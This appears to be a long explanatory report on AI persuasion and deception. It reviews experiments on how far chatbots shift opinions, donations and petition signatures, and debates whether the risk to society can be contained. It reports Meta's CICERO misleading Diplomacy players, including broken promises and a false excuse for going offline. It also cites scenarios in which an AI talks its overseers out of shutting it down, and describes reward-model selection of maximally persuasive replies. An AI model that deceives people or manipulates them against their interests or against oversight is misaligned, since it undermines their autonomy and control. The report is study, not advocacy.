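# Do AI persuasion and deception put society at risk, and can the risk be contained?

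## What exactly is claimed, and what do persuasion, manipulation and deception mean?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. Most research on it concerns large language models, which learn to write and converse from enormous amounts of text and are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A chatbot can argue for a candidate, talk someone out of a conspiracy theory, raise money for a charity or sell a worthless investment. Some AI systems also mislead people without anyone telling them to.

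People disagree about how much harm AI persuasion and deception will do. One side expects containment, meaning that the harm stays small even though the capability exists, because influence has natural limits and safeguards stop much of the harm that those limits don't prevent. The other side expects cheap, widely trusted AI persuaders that can run nonstop to spread fraud, manipulation and misinformation well beyond what human persuaders manage. Some of the disagreement, but not all, arises because the two sides use the same few words in different senses.

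### Where the worry came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an influential early statement of the worry, lists social manipulation among the powers that could let an advanced AI overcome human resistance. Later writers added more specific scenarios, which Tarsney (2024) summarizes in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*. Such a system might talk people into connecting it to the internet or copying its code to another machine, or talk them out of switching it off at a crucial moment.

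In 2014 no machine could negotiate competently in plain English, but by 2022 one could, at least in a game. Meta's CICERO plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players bargain in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and promises aren't binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that CICERO played 40 online games against 82 people who weren't told that one player was a machine, and scored more than double its opponents' average. Its designers built it to be "largely honest and helpful". A planning program chose the moves, a language model wrote messages to match them, and filters removed messages that contradicted the plan or would weaken CICERO's position.

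Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read the game records for *AI Deception* and found that CICERO misled people anyway. Playing as France, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England it would defend against any such invasion. Once England believed the promise, CICERO reported back to Germany. In another case, after a server failure took it offline for ten minutes, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

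In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) counted how often CICERO persuaded human players and broke promises to them, instead of collecting examples. CICERO won 20 of their 24 games, but only 10.9% of its attempts to change a human player's move succeeded, compared with 21.1% of attempts by other humans. It also broke promises less often, in 0.76% of its messages to humans compared with 1.5% of messages between humans. This second comparison is shaky, because about half of the broken promises that their software flagged were false alarms. Their ethics statement makes the containment claim that these abilities "do not significantly risk society". They give no argument for this, and results from a board game could hardly provide one.

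*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop CICERO. His account partly reconciles the two findings, because a system that rarely lies about its plans can still mislead people rather well. When CICERO planned to attack someone, every honest message it could write would give the attack away, so the filter rejected them all and the victim heard nothing. After letting down an ally, it quite often apologised for not having seen the ally's message in time, presumably because human players in its training data wrote such things after a silence.

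Critics in The Conversation called it "short-sighted" to think of such game-playing systems as benign, since skills developed for games can end up in other products. Meta replied that the models only played Diplomacy and that it had no plans to use the work commercially. Meta was surely right about CICERO itself, but the lesson about training applies more widely. The designers aimed for honesty, yet optimising the system to win produced misleading behaviour in a way they had not prevented.

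In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted on X that AI would reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, which "may lead to some very strange outcomes". Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, quotes the post and grants that AI has nominally reached superhuman persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. But Tadepalli argues that the strange outcomes have not appeared, at least in politics and on social media.

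### What the words mean

Persuasion is any communication meant to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion gives the person reasons and evidence they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses or weakens their ability to reason. Deception, which means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) make roughly these distinctions.

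Suppose a customer asks a lender's chatbot for a £5,000 loan at 20% a year. The loan costs about £186 a month and £6,690 in total if repaid over three years, or about £132 a month and £7,950 in total over five. The lender earns more on the longer loan, so it uses the chatbot to sell that one.

The chatbot might show the monthly payment and total cost of both loans and argue that the smaller payment leaves more money for rent. This is rational persuasion, because the customer can check the sums and say no. If the customer has mentioned a daughter's school trip, the chatbot might instead keep bringing up how disappointed she will be and add that the offer closes in ten minutes. Even if the deadline is real and every word is true, this is manipulation, because it relies on pressure instead of reasons. If the chatbot quotes only the monthly payments and lets the customer conclude that the five-year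 loan is cheaper, that is deception, even though every sentence is true. The crudest form of deception is a plain lie, such as saying there is no fee for early repayment when the contract includes one.

The borders between persuasion, manipulation and deception are blurry. Jones and Bergen say nobody can draw a clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion when facts are used selectively, and most sales talk falls in this grey area. Tarsney thinks AI makes the grey area more dangerous than it used to be. Societies tolerate salesmen's half-truths partly because people are roughly equal in intelligence and know what to expect of one another, and neither condition necessarily holds with a machine.

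"Deliberately" is hard to apply to machines, because philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions. Park and colleagues avoid the question by defining deception through behaviour, as the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Tarsney considers only the effect on the listener, and counts a statement as deceptive if it leads people away from what they would believe with all the relevant information and enough time to think. That definition covers the monthly-payment trick, but also innocent mistakes. Jones and Bergen add a narrower category, strategic deception, for a system that can give the true answer but gives a false one when a reward or an instruction favours it. This is probably the most useful reading of "deliberately", because a researcher can test it. For example, a researcher could remove the chatbot's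 incentive to sell. If the chatbot then mentions the early-repayment fee, the incentive was producing the lie. If it still gets the fee wrong, it is more likely misinformed.

Some writers use these terms differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, limits persuasion to offering reasons that a person can inspect, which excludes manipulation. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an essay for the research group Forethought, also includes lying, emotional pressure, capturing attention and changing what people think others will do (for example, convincing each general that all the others support a coup). So when Simon expects persuasion to run into limits and Linch calls it potentially catastrophic, they are talking about partly different things.

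Rational persuasion can be powerful. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that really is in their interest and show them the evidence. An AI could be superhumanly good at spotting deals that suit both the listener and whoever runs the AI. On this view, an AI could be at least as persuasive as rational persuasion allows, and tricks could make it more persuasive still.

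Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, also separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done by the attempt itself, because manipulation fails to respect a person's capacity to decide. Outcome harm is the damage that follows if the attempt works and the new belief or action is bad for the person. A customer who sees through the school-trip talk and walks away has suffered only process harm. The European Union's AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes, banning certain manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". The dispute about risk to society is also about outcomes, though a count of manipulative attempts can serve as an early warning.

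### The two arguments

The containment argument, at its strongest, goes like this:

1. AI systems can carry out complex persuasive and deceptive tasks, some of them better than skilled people can.
2. To do serious harm, a persuader also needs reach (enough people, or the right few), their attention, their openness to changing their minds, and something at stake, such as a vote, savings or a decision about safety.
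3. These things are scarce, and being better at arguing does not supply them. Where they do come together, people and institutions can defend them.
4. So the capability does not by itself threaten society significantly.

Nobody serious disputes the first premise any more, and the second is close to common sense, so the argument depends mainly on the third. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part; getting someone's attention is hard, and changing a view they already hold is harder. Tadepalli adds that people who sign up for experiments agree to give their attention, which nobody does for a stranger's social media account. Jones and Bergen record two further reasons to expect little change. Machines might not improve on the best human messages, or messages from opposing sides might cancel out. The first reason has become much less plausible. The second still has some force in elections but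 very little in fraud, where no rival campaign is trying to persuade the victim otherwise.

The words "by itself" in the conclusion also deserve notice. They leave open that the same capability becomes dangerous once a company puts it inside a product that people consult every day. The opposing argument starts from there:

1. The cost of a tailored, persuasive conversation is falling.
2. Reach is growing, because one operator can run a great many conversations at once and because people take more and more of their questions to AI.
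3. People come to trust assistants that are usually right, and a trusted assistant already has the attention and the open mind that a stranger must fight for.
4. Defences lag, since laws, customs and ordinary suspicion grew up around human persuaders.
5. So serious harm becomes likely as the capability spreads, unless somebody acts to prevent it.

In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?*, the marketing scholar Jacob Teeny describes an "industrialization of influence", because AI can quickly and cheaply tailor a message to one person, which used to take a human seller's time. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* identifies the scale, speed and coordination of AI content as the main risk, more than the strength of any single message. Tarsney doubts that rival persuaders will cancel each other out, because AI is improving so fast that one party could gain an edge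 in an election by getting a cutting-edge system a few months sooner.

The ease of producing messages in large numbers does not alone defeat the containment argument, though, because messages that nobody reads persuade nobody. People's trust in the AI would defeat it. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a person whose most capable adviser is an AI. When the AI makes a false claim, it presents the claim as helpfully as its true ones, and the other sources that corroborate it trace back to the same AI. The person therefore has no particular reason to suspect that claim.

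Linch takes the argument furthest, claiming that persuasion is a key capability in many of the most likely early routes to an AI takeover. But Linch rates mid-2026 systems only somewhere between the median human and the median professional at persuasion in real-world settings, and so concedes much of what the containment side claims about the present. Simon expects the bottlenecks to hold for the foreseeable future. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long premise 3 of the containment argument will stay true, and for which harms.

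### How researchers measure persuasion

Evidence for either side comes in four kinds, which people often confuse. Capability is what a system can do when instructed to. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change as a result. Real-world effect is what happens outside the laboratory, where people can end the conversation. A high score on one need not mean a high score on another. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often their model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists extremist recruiters and fake job applicants among the people already using AI, but notes that such examples do not show how effective the influence is.

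Researchers measure propensity by reading or classifying what the model writes. To measure efficacy, they randomly assign people to a chatbot or a control group, because people who choose to talk to a political chatbot probably already differ from those who don't. In the design that Akbulut and colleagues used, all participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the experiment. In between, some chatted with a model for at least five exchanges, while the control group turned over information cards. The cards also favored one side, so the comparison measures what the conversation adds to one-sided information. The same chatbot would probably look more persuasive if the control group read nothing relevant.

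Suppose, as an invented example, that both groups start at an average of 43, the control group ends at 45 and the chatbot group ends at 55. The effect is 10 points, because the chatbot group moved 12 points but would have moved 2 anyway. Researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread, to compare studies that use different scales. If the standard deviation is 25, the effect is 10/25 = 0.4 standard deviations.

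The number of people who change sides when attitudes shift by ten points on a scale depends on how opinion was spread beforehand. If answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25, raising the average from 45 to 55 increases the share of people above the midpoint of 50 from about 42% to 58%. On a yes-or-no question, that would be a gain of 16 percentage points. If half the population sits at 10 and the other half at 90, adding ten points to everyone moves nobody across the midpoint. A headline figure in "points" therefore means little unless the reader knows the original spread of opinion and whether the figure refers to points on a scale or percentage points of people.

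Studies also need enough participants. With 50 people in each group and that spread, the 95% margin of error on the effect is about 10 points either way, which is enough to hide the effect. With 1,000 in each group, the margin is about 2 points. Good studies are also preregistered, meaning the researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data, so they cannot pick whichever comparison came out well afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all four experiments in their contest between AI and human experts, which covered 18,978 conversations.

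People can easily move a slider to report a changed opinion, so Akbulut and colleagues also asked participants for a commitment in principle and then for one involving money. They could not go much further, because no ethics board would approve an experiment that risked seriously harming participants. They call their measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative" because a conversation mixes honest reasons with tricks, and the change in belief does not show which caused it. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* argues for counting attempts as well, because a pitch that fails in testing may still work on vulnerable people who were not tested. Measurement therefore remains poor, and Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, judges that people understand AI's persuasive abilities substantially less well than its skill at mathematics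 or hacking.

### What would count as significant

Neither side usually says how much harm would make the risk significant, so almost any amount of damage could be described as "not a significant risk". Advertisers, propagandists and con artists already do harm without AI, so only the harm that AI adds should count. Four outcomes would count as significant on that basis.

One kind of risk to society is lasting harm to a large share of a population, even if each person loses little. Akbulut and colleagues point out that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society. Park and colleagues warn of such slow damage in the form of persistent false beliefs and growing polarisation, which are also the hardest effects to attribute to AI. Large losses are easier to see. A fraud that empties the savings of one person in a thousand is a disaster even though it doesn't change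 average opinion.

A changed election would count even if the shift in opinion were tiny. If one candidate leads another by one percentage point, a net switch of just over half a percent of voters to the rival would change the result. An effect too small for most experiments to detect could cause that switch, but it would have to push voters in one direction, and nearly all elections have wider margins.

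The last outcome, the loss of human control over AI, is the one that worried Bostrom. To cause it, an AI system would need to persuade only the few people who decide whether to connect it, copy it or switch it off, not the wider public.

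## How persuasive is AI when people agree to talk to it?

A ten-minute text conversation with a chatbot trying to persuade people typically moves their views on a policy by about ten points on a 0 to 100 scale. Views of famous politicians move less, and most of the change fades within a year. These estimates come from a few very large experiments that researchers have run since late 2024. They are solid, but they only measure the effect on paid volunteers, mostly British or American, who had agreed to have a conversation.

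### Policies and candidates

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest of these experiments, in which AI models argued for positions on 707 political issues in typed conversations with British adults. Compared with a control group, the conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points on the 0 to 100 scale, and by 15.2 points among people who had started out disagreeing. The 9.4-point average includes some small, old models. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points.

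Accounts of the experiment's size differ. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped run it, counts 19 AI models, while other accounts count the 17 underlying models these came from. The preprint reports 76,977 participants, but notes on Fabio Giglietto's site about the version published in *Science* give 42,357. People could have more than one conversation, so the larger figure probably counts some of them more than once.

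Participants needed only two exchanges with the chatbot to earn their fee, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. Talking to the model was also more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), an American study, had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. The British result is probably the better guide, because the gap was only about three points and a smaller experiment could easily miss it.

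Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tried the same approach on candidate preferences in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025. In late summer 2024, about 2,300 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump out of 100, then spent about six minutes with a chatbot arguing for one of them. According to Nature Asia, they knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, reports that Harris voters moved almost four points and Trump voters about 2.3, so one of the two accounts has probably swapped the sides. David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American that a shift of this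 size is "not a huge effect".

The effect was bigger in Canada and Poland. Before both countries' 2025 elections, the team repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, and chatbots moved people about ten points towards the candidate they liked less. News Central TV, in *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, quotes Rand's estimate that roughly one in ten participants there changed how they intended to vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States.

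The most likely reason for the difference is that Americans had been hearing about Trump for nine years, so a chatbot had few new arguments to offer and few undecided people to persuade. A shift of one voter in 25 would still decide a close election if every voter had the conversation and only one side owned the chatbot, but neither condition is realistic.

### Advertisements, debaters and canvassers

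Political campaigns already persuade people without AI, so it is useful to compare AI with their current methods. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments. In August 2025, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second campaign advertisement for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that American states charge their own residents. Others chatted with one of four AI models that argued for the same policy, and a third group watched an unrelated video. The advertisement raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

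These figures are shares of people, unlike the 9.4 scale points of the British experiment. The claim that frontier models beat campaign advertising rests on less evidence than the sample size suggests. Only four of the seven models were compared directly with an advertisement, and only on immigration, because a technical fault showed viewers a blank page instead of the minimum wage advertisement. For the minimum wage, Chen and colleagues took the advertisement's effect from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the samples. The result was 5.9 percentage points for the advertisement and 13.6 for the chatbots. The second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models but did not include an advertisement.

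The comparison was also uneven in length. The chatbot wrote 614 words in the median conversation, perhaps four times what a speaker can say in a minute. Advertisements can reach people who never asked to see them, and the experiment doesn't measure the cost of each converted voter, which a campaign would want to know. Still, an earlier study by some of the same researchers found no clear difference between advertisements and an older Claude model, so the gap seems to be new.

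Anthropic's Claude was the most persuasive model and xAI's Grok was roughly the least. In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the share of people holding a given view on the minimum wage by 16.7 percentage points, and Grok 4 changed it by 10.7. All the models were more persuasive when arguing for the liberal side of an issue. That could reflect the models, the two issues or the people, since conservatives on an issue heard the liberal arguments and liberals heard the conservative ones.

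A tougher test sets AI against professional persuaders and competitive debaters. In November 2026 Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues revised their study comparing AI with human experts and retitled it *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Each participant discussed one of ten British policy questions by text, for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who chose the issues, had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

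| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points on a 0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours, using a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
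| AI | A prompt telling it to argue with information | About 13 |

The coaching tool let debaters reread their old conversations, see how far each one had shifted the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with about 50% more factual claims. Their scores rose by one point, which could easily be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points in that round of the experiment.

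A few people could be much more persuasive than the human average, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's effect. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

The AI won convincingly, but under particular conditions. Canvassers normally use their voices and faces, and the ones in this study, who had already had a median of about 10,000 conversations, had to type. The software also blocked pasting and stopped people from composing a message while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that these rules may have slowed the humans down, and that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the experts they recruited. The result doesn't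 show that AI would be more persuasive than a friend, a doctor or a good salesperson talking face to face.

### Getting people to act

In the last part of the contest, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations instead of opinions. They gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

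In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address, and the researchers counted only those who finished. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025 and by 19.7 points in March 2026. The larger effect doesn't by itself show that AI got better at persuading people to sign, because the later round used different prompts and some different petitions, and only two of its four models were newer.

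The petition study also found no significant correlation, across versions of the chatbot, between how far it moved attitudes and how many people signed. It compared only 15 versions in one round and 8 in the other, too few to rule out a moderate link. Telling the AI to argue with facts about the issue raised support for the petition the most but increased signatures the least (by 16.2 percentage points, against 23.7 when the AI could choose freely among seven techniques, including arguing with facts).

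Attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Much of the headline effect is therefore AI getting sympathisers to act on views they already held. That seems less sinister than changing minds, and charities do it all the time, but it could matter a good deal in politics, where getting existing supporters to vote is often more important to a campaign than winning new ones.

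### Why AI beats the experts

Elite debaters wrote 54 words per message on average and spent about 95 seconds on each. The AI wrote 294 words and began replying in under a second. To test how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues built a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and kept its messages to roughly the debaters' length.

The handicap reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, which erased its advantage: the estimated difference between it and the coached debaters was now zero, give or take about 1.7 points. Conversations had as many exchanges as before, but the number of checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. Their sense that it understood them also fell, but only about half as much. Message for message, then,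 the AI argued about as well as a coached champion, and its earlier advantage came from writing five times as much without making anyone wait.

Hackenburg and colleagues think people are persuaded by the claims made in a conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. The 707-issue experiment, in which they randomly gave the AI one of eight sets of instructions, also supports this view. The AI moved opinion by 8.3 points when told simply to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. With the instruction to use facts, however, a smaller share of the most persuasive models' claims was true. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two techniques well regarded by human campaigners, did worse than the simple instruction. Moral reframing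 presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing relies on sympathetic questions and the exchange of personal stories.

However, neither experiment isolates the effect of the number of claims. The handicap changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so it shows that output matters but not which part of it. Even if making more claims is what persuades people, the reason is unclear. Each claim might persuade them a little more, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims on it.

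Speed and length might also persuade people by leaving them less opportunity to think of objections. Someone who receives 300 words every few seconds has less time to do this than someone who waits a minute and a half for a short paragraph. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility but point out that beliefs people adopt without much scrutiny usually fade faster, and the AI's effects faded no faster than the humans' did. Participants didn't know for certain that they were talking to a machine, so this explanation depends more on the pace of the conversation than on deference to computers.

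Deference may still make AI more persuasive when people know they are talking to a machine. Jillian Fisher, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told Science News that she suspects people see machines as less fallible than humans. If so, AI can easily lose that advantage. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried over three rounds to talk people out of economic misconceptions, and was less successful when they saw it as politically biased.

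### Where the studies disagree about facts

Chen and colleagues copied the fact-heavy instructions from the 707-issue experiment word for word and found no overall benefit. On immigration, in their first experiment, chatbots with those instructions raised support by 19.6 percentage points, compared with 21.0 for chatbots with plain instructions. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.9 and 13.3.

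They say the effect of telling a model to use facts depends on the model, with Claude and Grok becoming more persuasive and GPT less so. The evidence is stronger for the losses than for the gains. GPT-4.1's persuasive effect fell from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7 when it was told to use facts, and that of its successor, GPT-5, fell from 20.4 to 11.0. Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 18.5 to 19.2, a change well within the margin of error.

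Chen and colleagues also had an AI model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Naming sources and citing numbers had no detectable association with changes of opinion. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person phone their state representative, had the strongest association. But the change of opinion could easily have led to the call to action, because it makes more sense for a chatbot to suggest a phone call to someone who is already changing their mind.

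The two teams' results are compatible if newer models already supply, unprompted, about as many facts as people can use, so that asking for more only displaces other effective techniques. Nobody has tested this directly. The 707-issue experiment covers far more subjects, while Chen and colleagues tested only two, but with more recent models. The handicap experiment remains the best evidence that the number of facts matters, because it changed what the AI could produce, not just what it was told to emphasise.

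### Training helps more than personal data

Developers can also train a model to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 persuasive conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open-weight models 2.3 points more persuasive. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, the effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference.

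The method added less to commercial models, about 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts are so alike that choosing among them makes little difference. But ordinary commercial post-training can also have large effects. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a bigger gain than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in model scale. OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods in detail, so outsiders can't tell which change was responsible. The result with the laptop-sized model is a bigger problem for containment, because no company's rules apply to a model that runs on someone's own machine.

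Giving AI personal data made it only slightly more persuasive, although many people fear it will find the argument that suits each individual. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some chatbots the participant's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. In other versions, the training also used nine facts about the participant, such as age, gender and party. Overall, these methods added 0.43 points, and none added as much as one point in any experiment. Argyle and colleagues likewise found that tailored messages weren't clearly better than a generic one.

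This is probably because a conversation is already personal. Someone who worries about the cost of a policy will say so, and the chatbot can address that worry without having seen a profile. The test also used fairly little personal information, so it doesn't show what an assistant could do with a year of someone's questions about their health, work and marriage.

### How long the change lasts

One month after the 707-issue experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained among people who had talked to GPT-4o. In the American election experiment, about a third of the effect remained after a month, according to News Central TV.

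The longest follow-up comes from the contest with human experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. About two-thirds of the original group, 2,782 people, replied. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation test also received a fresh £1 after about four and a half months. By then, donations did not differ detectably between people who had talked to the AI, a canvasser or neither.

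The remaining shift of 1.9 points is small, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3. That it lasted is some evidence against a common worry about survey experiments, that participants report a change of mind because they think the researchers want one. Few people would keep doing that for ten months. But this applies only to the part of the shift that lasted, and some of the eleven points that disappeared may never have been real changes of opinion.

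Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would renew the effect or whether people would tire of them. This matters because one persuasive chat a year would have little lasting effect, while people who use chatbots every day could in principle hear the same case repeatedly.

### What the experiments leave out

Nearly all these participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and the British studies that report their rates paid about £12 an hour. The participants had chosen to take part, and the researchers screened out people who failed checks on their attention or their writing. Such screening is good practice when measuring an effect, but it makes the results a poor guide to how many people would respond outside the study. The averages barely reflect people who would close the window after one message.

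Participants also heard only one side. The control groups chatted about neutral subjects, watched an unrelated video or had no persuasive conversation, and nobody went on to talk to a chatbot arguing the opposite case, as voters might in an election. The stakes were low, at most a pound or a signature. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the results might differ for larger donations, votes and medical decisions.

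Some of these limits could make AI look less persuasive than it is. Participants talked for a few minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot, rather than with an assistant they already trusted. The limit that most clearly suggests the risk can be contained is that researchers paid for participants' attention, which AI may not get outside a study. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by the equivalent of 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use barely moved it.

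## Why might a large effect in an experiment become a small one in public life?

Experiments on AI persuasion begin with people who have agreed to talk. Outside the laboratory, most people ignore a stranger's message, and many of those who do change their minds soon return to their old views. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, which found that persuasion hidden in ordinary chatbot use had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. These limits make a persuasive chatbot look fairly harmless when a campaign uses it, but they are less reassuring when the persuader is an assistant that people already use every day.

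### The bottleneck argument

Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, expects several bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion "for good and ill". A health service that wanted chatbots to persuade smokers to quit would meet the same obstacles as a propagandist. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion". Participants volunteer their attention, which a canvasser would first have to win, and they treat the chatbot as a trustworthy source by default. Tadepalli also suspects that they don't hold their views very strongly, since they were willing to take part.

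The argument comes down to a multiplication:

people changed = people approached × share who engage × average effect on those who engage × share of the effect that lasts

A chatbot's effect on public opinion depends on how many people talk to it and how much those conversations change their views, so the effect will be small if either number is small. A better model mainly makes the conversations more persuasive, but there is more room for growth in getting people to talk. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, conversations with chatbots raised the share of people holding a given view on the minimum wage by 13.6 percentage points, and even a perfect persuader could increase that effect at most about sevenfold. Tadepalli reports that only 1.7% of voters replied when one American campaign had AI chatbots text them, a figure that could in principle grow almost sixtyfold.

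The formula assumes that people who engage in real life respond like the people in the experiments, which is probably wrong. Someone who answers a political text probably cares more about politics than average and has firmer opinions, in which case the formula overestimates the effect. It would underestimate the effect if most people who reply are undecided voters looking for help.

The evidence is also stronger for some obstacles than for others. Scarce attention has the most support. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still see little political news even if AI is widely used. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it remains unclear to what extent people would choose to have long, information-heavy conversations like those that persuaded participants in the institute's research. Fading is also well documented, with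 most of a conversation's effect disappearing within months.

Resistance from people's prior views is a weaker explanation for the smaller effect. In the laboratory, people who disagree with the chatbot tend to change their views more than people who half agree with it, partly because they have more room to move. Strong views might still stop people from starting the conversation, which would reduce the share who engage but not the effect on those who do.

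Rival campaigns can also shrink the effect. Stafford points out in *Language models are persuasive* that anyone a chatbot persuades during an election campaign will probably meet persuasion in the other direction, and that whatever led them to their old view will still influence them afterwards. In the formula, the rival campaign's total is subtracted from the first. This is plausible for public campaigning, such as television advertising, where each side can see what it has to answer, but a rival can't reply to a private conversation it never hears about.

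### What it costs to persuade a voter

A year before their tests of newer models, some of the same researchers tried to estimate the cost of getting people's attention, which researchers can take for granted in an experiment. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses the political scientist John Zaller's division of persuasion into two steps. A person has to receive a message before they can accept it, and nearly all AI experiments measure only acceptance.

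Two experiments with 10,417 people also began by testing whether people accept a message once they receive it. Chatbots running on Claude models from 2024 and early 2025 were about as persuasive as videos made by humans. In the first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute film of a teacher each raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points. About five points of that increase remained five weeks later.

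The researchers then spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat with an AI, and 55 people typed at least one message. Including about five cents to run the model, each conversation cost $3.68. If each has a lasting effect of five percentage points, it takes 20 conversations to gain one supporter, at a cost of $74. Offering people a dollar to chat lowered the cost per supporter to $53, and recruiting through the survey website Prolific lowered it to $48. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the range in the published version of the paper is $48 to $75.

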